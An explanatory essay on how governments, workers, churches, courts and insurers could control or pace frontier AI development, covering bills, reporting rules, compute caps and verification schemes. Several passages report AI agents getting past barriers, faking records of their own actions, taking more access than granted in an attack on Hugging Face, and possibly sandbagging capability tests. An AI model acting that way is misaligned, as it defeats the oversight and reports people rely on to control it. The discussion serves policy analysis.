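| Can it act by itself? | No | It can spread but not plan | No | No | Yes |

People controlled dangerous technologies best when cheating was visible, few actors mattered, and those actors had little to lose or could sell something else. Relatively few actors matter in AI, and training is fairly visible, which makes control easier. The profits at stake make it harder, as does the fact that models are easier to copy than anything else in the table.

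The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is most useful for chips. A government needs uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and an AI company needs a huge number of advanced chips to train a leading model. Only a few factories make these chips, and those factories depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could count chips much as they account for uranium, which gives efforts to control AI a starting point that efforts to control biology lack.

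The history of uranium also suggests how such control could weaken. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, but Ord notes that there was far too much low-grade ore elsewhere for this to last. After the war, small teams also got centrifuges to work, which separated uranium about 50 times as efficiently as other methods. Better software similarly reduces the number of chips needed to train a model. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, as Tom Cunningham and his colleagues estimate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 3,700 in three years, and an inspector who looked only for the largest data centres would miss the training run.

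Chips are also harder to police than enriched uranium because most of their uses are harmless. Many hospitals and banks use AI chips, but few have any reason to own enriched uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that a country gains little from more nuclear bombs once it can destroy its attacker after a surprise attack. Nuclear rivals therefore have a natural place to stop, whereas there is no obvious point at which a better AI system stops being an advantage.

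The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a bomb has no aims and does not act on its own. Governments control nuclear weapons by controlling people, such as the officials who might order a bomb or the engineers who might sell a design. In 2026, AI agents got past the barriers around them and experimented with faking records of what they had done. An inspector who relied on such records would have to consider that the AI being inspected might have written them.

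Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in that a bomb doesn't design its successor. Britain had to assemble a team of physicists before it could build its own bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on the fact that such people retire. A model that has learned how to train other models keeps that skill for as long as its file exists, and anyone who copies the file gets much of the skill too. If governments halted AI research for a generation, the knowledge might still survive intact on a hard drive.

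Restraint could be easier with AI in one respect, because a system that nobody can control threatens its builders too. The closest nuclear parallel is the fear that a chain reaction would ignite the atmosphere. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the Earth into a star. Neither side wanted that outcome, and each would have had good reason to stop if its physicists had found the danger was real. But they would have had to believe the calculation, and people who disagree about AI have no such calculation to check.

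Governments began to control nuclear weapons after two cities were destroyed, and they had decades to improve their methods because the remaining bombs did nothing unless somebody used them. People may not get a second chance with a system that can resist correction. For such a system, the biologists who warned about mirror life a decade early are probably a better model than the diplomats who negotiated after Hiroshima.

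## What governments can do

People have controlled dangerous technologies best when few actors mattered and cheating was visible. Governments can help create both conditions for AI. They can require companies to report what happens inside their laboratories, and they can slow every company in a country at once, which no company can do alone. As of December 2026, they have few laws that would let them do either.

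### Why people inside the companies asked for limits

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, identifies three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow it down is a good response. The institute found some evidence for the first claim but thought the other two rested more on argument.

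A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, but a rule that binds them all leaves their positions much the same, so employees may have reason to want a government to hold back their own employers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar case in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and on 30 November he proposed five rules for legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants companies to assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders to test it. Evaluators would work inside companies with the access of an employee. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help improve later ones, and the government could block training when capabilities get ahead of safeguards.

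Companies that ask for regulation also have their own interests. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already proposed and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Amodei's November proposals go much further than the draft.

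The companies have also paused some work on their own. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It also plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing a model and using it for research. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In September, after an agent got past an internet filter, OpenAI said it would stop most work in which its most capable models use tools.

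The companies probably lost something by pausing. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its other research. No competitor could rely on a pause like that when deciding whether to slow down too.

### Where the law stands

The European Union has the broadest law, the AI Act. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

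In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

All these laws are weakest inside the companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin. A developer uses its best systems for its own research before it sells them. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't cover this use adequately or don't specify which figures companies must report. IFP adds that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack.

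The US federal government relies on promises that companies are not legally required to keep. In September the heads of six companies signed an AI accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". On 3 December his AI task force and the companies agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by the end of January.

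Members of Congress have proposed much more. The table compares five bills, none of which has passed.

| Bill | Who would watch the companies | Strongest power for the government |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refusing a licence to release a model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Blocking models and limiting how fast capabilities grow |
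| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, through incident reports | Ordering a slowdown or shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level agency | Enforcing a ban on superintelligence |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its worst flaw is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Trump signed it in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028, but Eli Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027.

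The president may well not sign it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will take over both houses in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

California could act sooner. Its governor has recommended emergency shutdown orders, continuous outside evaluation and a cap on the computing power companies use for AI that does AI research. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin points out that the incoming governor supports the plan, that Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in each house, and that companies can't move all their researchers out of the state within months. Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, admits that it could face problems in court.

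### Reporting, audits and licences

Chan and colleagues give governments three priorities: finding out how much AI research has been automated, developing ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for one. For the first, which takes the fewest resources, they suggest that companies report the share of research contributions that come from AI, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how they decide when to give research systems more freedom. Economists need much of this information to estimate whether self-improvement would speed up or fade.

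IFP wants companies to publish similar figures but doesn't want a law to force them. IFP would require companies to report only on incidents, risk management and the documents that describe how a model should behave, and it would protect whistleblowers. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic suggest that companies will withhold the most useful numbers if they have the choice. Compulsory reports that only the government and auditors can read would address the worry about trade secrets, though the public would then have to trust the government's interpretation of them.

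Companies' reports on their own AI may be unreliable, so someone has to check them. Chan and colleagues compare outside evaluators working inside an AI company to the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. These evaluators would need considerable technical skill. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. A single rack of the newest AI servers can cost over $3 million, so $84 million would buy fewer than thirty racks.

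A licence goes further than an audit because the company has to satisfy the government before it acts. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval to release an advanced model. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a stricter system, modelled on the supervision of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, reapproved every ten years, and that its executives would certify its safety every quarter under penalty of perjury.

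Licensing requires tests that reliably show that a model is safe. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps people make a virus, but nobody has a reliable test of whether a very capable model would resist correction. If a company needs a licence only to sell a model, it can also keep using an unlicensed one to build the next, and the gap between its own systems and everyone else's will widen. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by requiring tests before internal use too.

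Governments also need a way to stop a system that has already gone wrong. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents within 15 days, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, about 15% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) shows that the bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack, because it excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others and incidents during structured tests.

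### Liability

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they have followed every safety rule, so that they keep worrying about harm after they have complied.

Liability has a limited effect because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $50 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $10 billion a year on preventing the accident. Liability gives developers almost no incentive to prevent a permanent loss of control, since there might be no court left to hear the case. It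 is best suited to accidents like the one in July, which people survive and can trace to a company.

### Limits on computing power

California's proposed cap could slow an intelligence explosion considerably. One version of the growth equation reaches infinity after about 23 months. If the law allowed AI researchers only a tenth of the chips, every step would take ten times as long, and the process would take about 19 years. Better software would still speed up research, so the cap would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

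The figure depends on companies obeying, and it would be hard to tell if they didn't. The same model, on the same chips, might write code for a customer and help build its own successor on the same day. An inspector would have to know what the chips were being used for as well as how many there were.

American export controls have a similar problem. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers had been renting computing power on restricted chips through data centres in other countries, and that the Commerce Department didn't address this loophole until November, with an interim rule. A government that wants to keep its lead by controlling chips also has to resist its own companies' wish to sell them. By May, the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the main model involved.

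### Pacing, and how rivals could check on each other

IFP proposes a fairly narrow form of "pacing", a term that could mean almost anything between a reporting rule and a full stop. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, it would move people and chips from that research into safety work, better defences or useful products. IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies doing this yet, but wants CAISI to write the guidelines now because there may be no time later.

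The SAFE AI Act would allow a threshold that limits how fast capabilities grow. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year on its index, and a rule might hold them to the earlier rate of 15 points a year. But the measured speed depends heavily on the method, as METR found. A company with billions at stake would argue for the method that suited it, and might train its models to do badly on the index.

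A compulsory wait is easier to check. If training takes three months and a company immediately uses each model to build the next, it completes four rounds of improvement a year, or two with a 90-day wait. The wait matters more if training gets faster. A company that could train a model in a week might complete fifty rounds a year, but only about five with a 60-day wait. In Toby Ord's terms, generation times could no longer shrink towards zero. Companies might evade the rule by continuing to train the same model and calling it an update, so the law would have to say when a model counts as new.

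Within one country, courts can enforce such rules. Between rivals such as the United States and China, each side needs to see for itself that the other is complying, as inspectors do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IFP describes four ways to do this without revealing company secrets:

- Meters in a data centre record its power use, which helps to show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.
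- Secure hardware in the chips certifies facts about how people are using them.
- A checking system runs a small random sample of the data centre's jobs again and compares the results with what the owner declared.
- An AI inspector that both sides trust reads the confidential records, reports only whether the owner has broken the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

Random checks can catch large violations even when they cover few jobs. If a checking system repeats a random 1% of all jobs, an owner who hides 100 forbidden jobs has a 37% chance of avoiding detection, and one who hides 500 has less than a 1% chance. Fully automated research would probably involve many more jobs than that. But the system can check only the data centres it knows about, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones using satellite and infrared images and records of chip sales.

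The AI inspector looks like the weakest idea at present because each side would have to believe that the other hadn't tampered with it and that the AI wasn't deceiving them both.

The 
penalty must also be larger when violations are harder to detect. In the payoff table for two rival countries, a penalty of two points outweighed the one point that each gained by building. If inspectors catch only 40% of violations, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 points, and a country would again gain by cheating.

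None of these four methods is ready, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. It wants a consortium of government and industry to build trial data centres and run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that another team had broken them. IFP compares the task to Project Vela, in which an American military research agency developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was keeping to the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. It warns that without such tools, governments might have to resort to large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and agreements to pace AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

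In September the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but the announcement set no limits on what either country may build. IFP wants American officials to use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare for verification, which they could do before either country agrees to any limits.

### A ban until conditions are met

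Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think pacing is too weak. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until the government had set safety rules, according to Common Dreams. The bill is stricter than the public statement of October 2025, which called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and the public supported it.

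A ban on superintelligence would be hard to apply because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be before training it. By the time tests showed that a system was superintelligent, someone would already have broken the law, and it might be too late to enforce it. Lawmakers would therefore have to ban something that comes earlier and is easier to recognise, such as very large training runs or fully automated research. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Officials would still have to decide whether a researcher who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day is providing meaningful oversight.

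Deciding when to lift a conditional ban would be difficult too. Scientists disagree so much about AI that they might never reach a consensus, and a government eager for the benefits could appoint a panel sure to find one. Still, a conditional ban gives companies a reason to pay for safety research that might meet the conditions, whereas they could gain nothing from that research under a permanent ban.

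Amodei rejects both a ban and a full pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him calling a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but his critics don't want to leave that judgement to the company.

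### The case against slowing down

The most obvious drawback of slowing down is that cures and other benefits would arrive later. Even a small cut in the risk of extinction could justify a year's delay, but only if the delay really makes people safer. A rule that adds paperwork but lets models improve at the same pace would postpone the cures without making anyone safer. IFP hopes to avoid much of the delay in benefits by moving chips to products like AlphaFold, though companies might make less money from these than from a better general model.

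Rivals who don't pause are a more serious problem. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind the best American ones. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up less than a fifth of that lead if every American company copied it, while a one-year pause would use up all of it. The lead might shrink by less than this, because developers who are behind learn partly from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. But an American pause much longer than the lead makes sense only if China pauses too, or if American officials think the technology would be about as dangerous under American control as under Chinese control.

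Regulation could also give the regulator too much power. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favourite. This is easy to imagine because Trump already takes a close interest in particular firms. According to Lau and colleagues, he pressed Nvidia's directors in November to reinstate the chief executive who had just resigned, and they did. An official who can read every company's research reports and block any model would be very useful to a president and could put heavy pressure on companies.

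A company with far better AI than everyone else would also have too much power, so leaving companies alone doesn't solve the problem. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks superintelligence isn't coming and the danger comes from the people who control the technology. Someone who agrees with her has good reason to support audits and incident reports, but less reason to want an official with power over every training run. As part of their third priority, preparing society, Chan and colleagues want citizens' groups to have timely access to AI systems good enough to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI by the powerful. They also want governments to write emergency plans now for mass unemployment or a loss of control.

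### Limiting access and knowledge

Luuk proposes a different target. He thinks governments should worry less about how intelligent AI systems are and more about what they know and what they can touch. He sums up an agent's ability to affect the world as

IKC + KC + C

where I is its intelligence, K its relevant knowledge and C its control, meaning the actions it can actually take. Each runs from 0 to 1. An agent with the maximum of all three scores 3. Cutting its intelligence to a tenth leaves it at 2.1, because it can still follow known recipes and use its access. Cutting its knowledge to a tenth leaves it at 1.2, and cutting its control to a tenth leaves it at 0.3.

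The formula is a sketch, and the result follows from putting C in every term. But Luuk's simulations show how the idea might work. In a digital field, a nearly perfect agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred steps needed slow authorisation from outside, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The approvals delayed both agents but took up a much larger share of the faster one's time.

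Some biosecurity measures would be worthwhile even if no singularity ever came, because they would also protect people from human terrorists. IFP wants companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders, and it wants officials to restrict access to the small amount of data that would most help someone design a dangerous virus.

This protection is poorly suited to AI research, which is almost entirely digital. Luuk himself says the protection is weaker in digital work, and a company can't automate its research without giving AI systems wide access to its code and computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also started with very limited access and took more. Luuk suggests deliberately putting "physics in the loop". For example, a law might require a person to authorise every large training run with a physical key that no software can turn. This would be a useful barrier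 as long as that person understood what they were approving and felt free to refuse.

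## What citizens, churches, workers, courts and insurers can do

AI companies need land and electricity for their data centres, customers who will hand work to machines, and insurers who will cover the risk. People with no technical training or public office control some of these things and can withhold them. They have got data centres moved, protected some jobs and pushed a chatbot company to restrict what children can do. They are not known to have stopped any company from training a more capable model.

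### A statement with two conditions

Since October 2025, many opponents of superintelligence have supported the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be strong public buy-in.

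The signatories rarely agree on other issues. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and evangelical Christian leaders. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. An undated count on the statement's page was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

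Stuart Russell, who also signed the statement, wrote that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But nobody yet knows how to meet the first condition, so for now it would amount to a ban for the companies. The second condition would let the public refuse even if scientists were satisfied. The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or how to determine whether it does.

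Other groups have taken up the two conditions. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), it repeats the call for a halt and adds demands for off switches and for criminal penalties for some executives. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a British MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. No such proposal has become law, and it is hard to tell how much the statement contributed to them, because Miotti's own campaign group had been circulating a draft bill in the US Congress.

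### How firm public opinion is

If public buy-in is a condition, someone has to measure it, and the result depends heavily on the question asked. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published three days before the statement, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% wanted developers either to wait until they had proved superhuman AI safe and controllable or never to build it, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

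Just before answering, the respondents read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that its supporters promise enormous benefits and that its critics warn of extreme risks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reprints this description with the full results. The description is fair, but many people may have formed their opinion while answering. Some answers also contradict each other. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

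The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, recruited from online panels in June. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. A campaigner could therefore quote the same survey to show that most voters want a ban or that few do. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down.

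Almost every poll finds a wish for slower development and human control. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view, and that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can agree with both positions without weighing a tradeoff. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten still chose the careful approach, but voters split almost evenly over whether the industry, the states or Congress should oversee AI.

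These worries seldom decide how people vote. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh out of sixteen issues, while the economy came first with 84%. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters named AI as the single biggest issue facing the country. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, only 6% of senior congressional aides expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

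One reason may be that people expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an autumn poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society but 50% called it good for them personally. About two thirds saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Yet *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

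A third of the people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of human extinction. If they all meant it literally, AI would probably rank near the top of voting issues.

The polls even differ on which age group is more worried. The AI Policy Institute found much more concern among people over 65 than among people under 35, while the poll in the Los Angeles Times showed more among the young. This may be because online panels attract unusual respondents, or because opinion hasn't settled yet. If it hasn't settled, a serious accident or a well-funded campaign could change it quickly.

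### The Church on who is responsible

Churches can influence what people accept as an excuse, though they can't forbid a company to do anything. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not a form of it. A machine can calculate the results of a choice, but only a person can be morally responsible for it. If a hospital lets an AI system decide whom to treat first, the people who designed the system, bought it or followed its advice therefore remain responsible.

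Pope Leo XIV developed this view in his first encyclical, *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Encyclicals are among the most authoritative kinds of papal teaching. He writes that technology is not inherently evil but "is never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. He compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports that he also warned of wider inequality and weaker democracy.

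This is almost the opposite of Jacques Ellul's view that technique chooses for us. If Leo is right, an executive can't excuse a dangerous project by claiming somebody else would have built it anyway. The argument doesn't depend on believing in God. It applies less clearly to harm that nobody intended, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which no engineer had asked for. The best answer is probably that people who launch a system they can't predict are responsible for launching it.

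*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Holy See Press Office, 2026) notes that Leo signed the letter on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. That 1891 encyclical defended workers' right to form associations, and over the following decades it encouraged Catholic trade unions and political parties in Europe. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait decades. The Church could act faster as an employer. It runs thousands of hospitals and schools, and could bar their staff from handing certain decisions to a machine.

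There is no evidence yet that the encyclical has changed what any AI company does. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch, and that the Vatican has held talks with Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade. The companies may gain more from this contact than the Church does, but it doesn't seem to have softened the pope's position, since he still called for the world to "disarm" AI.

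Money is a more serious route to capture. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. A rival group, whose donors include OpenAI's president, had already raised more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws. A voter who sees an advertisement about AI may be seeing one side of a dispute between AI companies.

### Neighbours and workers who can refuse

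Public opinion has had its clearest effect on data centres. Pew Research Center found that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building them nearby, and only 8% like such leaders. Local councils often decide whether a company may build, and a few hundred angry residents can vote a councillor out at the next election.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer continued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system that needs much less water. Two months later Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, because of local opposition, and said it would look for another in the region. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed projects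 worth $98 billion between late March and June 2025.

These residents mostly changed decisions about where and how to build. Losing one site sets a company back some months and some money. Local opposition would slow AI as a whole only if it blocked sites faster than companies could find new ones, and some of those might be in countries with less oversight.

Residents who oppose data centres usually complain about water, noise and electricity bills, but some may really be objecting to AI. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a local data centre with no special rules for AI and no data centre, and 57% chose no data centre. That fell to 38% when the data centre came with AI safety rules and protection for jobs, even though these terms would not reduce the noise.

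Protests aimed at the AI companies have achieved less. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter held a hunger strike for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, asking it to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Newspapers covered the strike, but the company did not stop.

Workers have a stronger position because they can strike. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract they won, studios can't treat AI as a writer or make a writer use it, and must tell writers if any material the studios give them came from AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their new contract bars fully automated equipment and ties new semi-automated equipment to jobs for union members.

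Such contracts are enforceable, and they keep people in jobs where they can still notice a machine's mistakes. But a strike puts pressure on an employer only while the employer needs the strikers' work. If Jan Kulveit and his colleagues are right that AI will gradually take away workers' bargaining power, unions should negotiate these limits now. The contracts also cover only the employers who sign them, and nobody has yet used one to limit how AI companies automate their own research.

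One person's refusal changes very little. If a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about half a percent of it. A researcher who resigns is easier to replace than most people would like to think. But resignations can inform the public. Miotti describes a public outcry after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

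### Courts and insurers

A court can act on one person's complaint. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of them and killed himself. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. That autumn the company announced that it would stop letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Her lawsuit was one of the first causes of that decision but not the only one, since other families had sued by then and regulators were asking questions.

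Authors who sued Anthropic won the largest payment so far. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to destroy any model. The case changed how a careful company acquires books but had little effect on the pace of AI development.

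Lawsuits work badly against harms that haven't happened yet. American federal courts usually require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury of their own, and a general fear of extinction is unlikely to count. Cases also take years. Lawsuits may help safety most by forcing companies to hand over internal records, which outside evaluators can only request.

Insurers can influence how businesses use AI. A firm that can't insure an AI agent may decide not to use it, and one that wants a lower premium has a reason to accept testing. American fire insurers had a similar influence on electrical goods after 1894, when they began funding the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from a business's general liability policy. Others sell cover for it. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's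 of London began offering a policy, through the start-up Armilla, that pays out when a chatbot performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment.

AI is harder to insure than fire because so many firms use the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never get more than 140. If all the customers depend on one model that has a 1% chance of failing for everyone at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but a single $10 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

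An insurance exclusion doesn't necessarily stop a technology, though. Private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a nuclear accident could do, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money above what the insurers would pay. The industry went on to build nuclear power stations. A government that wanted to win an AI race could do the same for AI companies.

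### What other professions know

AI researchers understand their models better than outsiders do, but other professions have spent much longer learning how organisations fail and how distrustful rivals can check on each other.

Air accident investigators take control of the evidence and ask why each decision looked reasonable to the person who made it. In the United States, lawyers can't use the safety board's own report in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for the board to be frank about causes. After the attack on Hugging Face, a similar team of investigators could have secured OpenAI's records and asked why staff let the test continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July. The outside investigators OpenAI invited worked on its terms and spent most of their six days studying what the agents had done.

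Arms-control inspectors have had to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. British and Norwegian scientists developed a device for this that measures the object's radiation and shows only a green or red light. One way to make such a device trustworthy is to build several identical copies, let the inspectors pick some at random to take apart, and use the rest to measure the host country's object. China and the United States could check the meters in each other's data centres the same way, so that neither would have to trust equipment it hadn't been able to examine.

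Biosafety specialists match the strength of containment to the danger of the experiment. Anthropic loosely copied this idea in 2023 when it defined its AI safety levels, but the company itself decides which level applies. In biology, American institutions that receive federal money for recombinant DNA research need a committee to review it, and at least two members must come from outside the institution and represent the local community. Before OpenAI started its agents, a similar committee could have asked the company who would stop the test if the agents got out, and why so many of the tasks were impossible.
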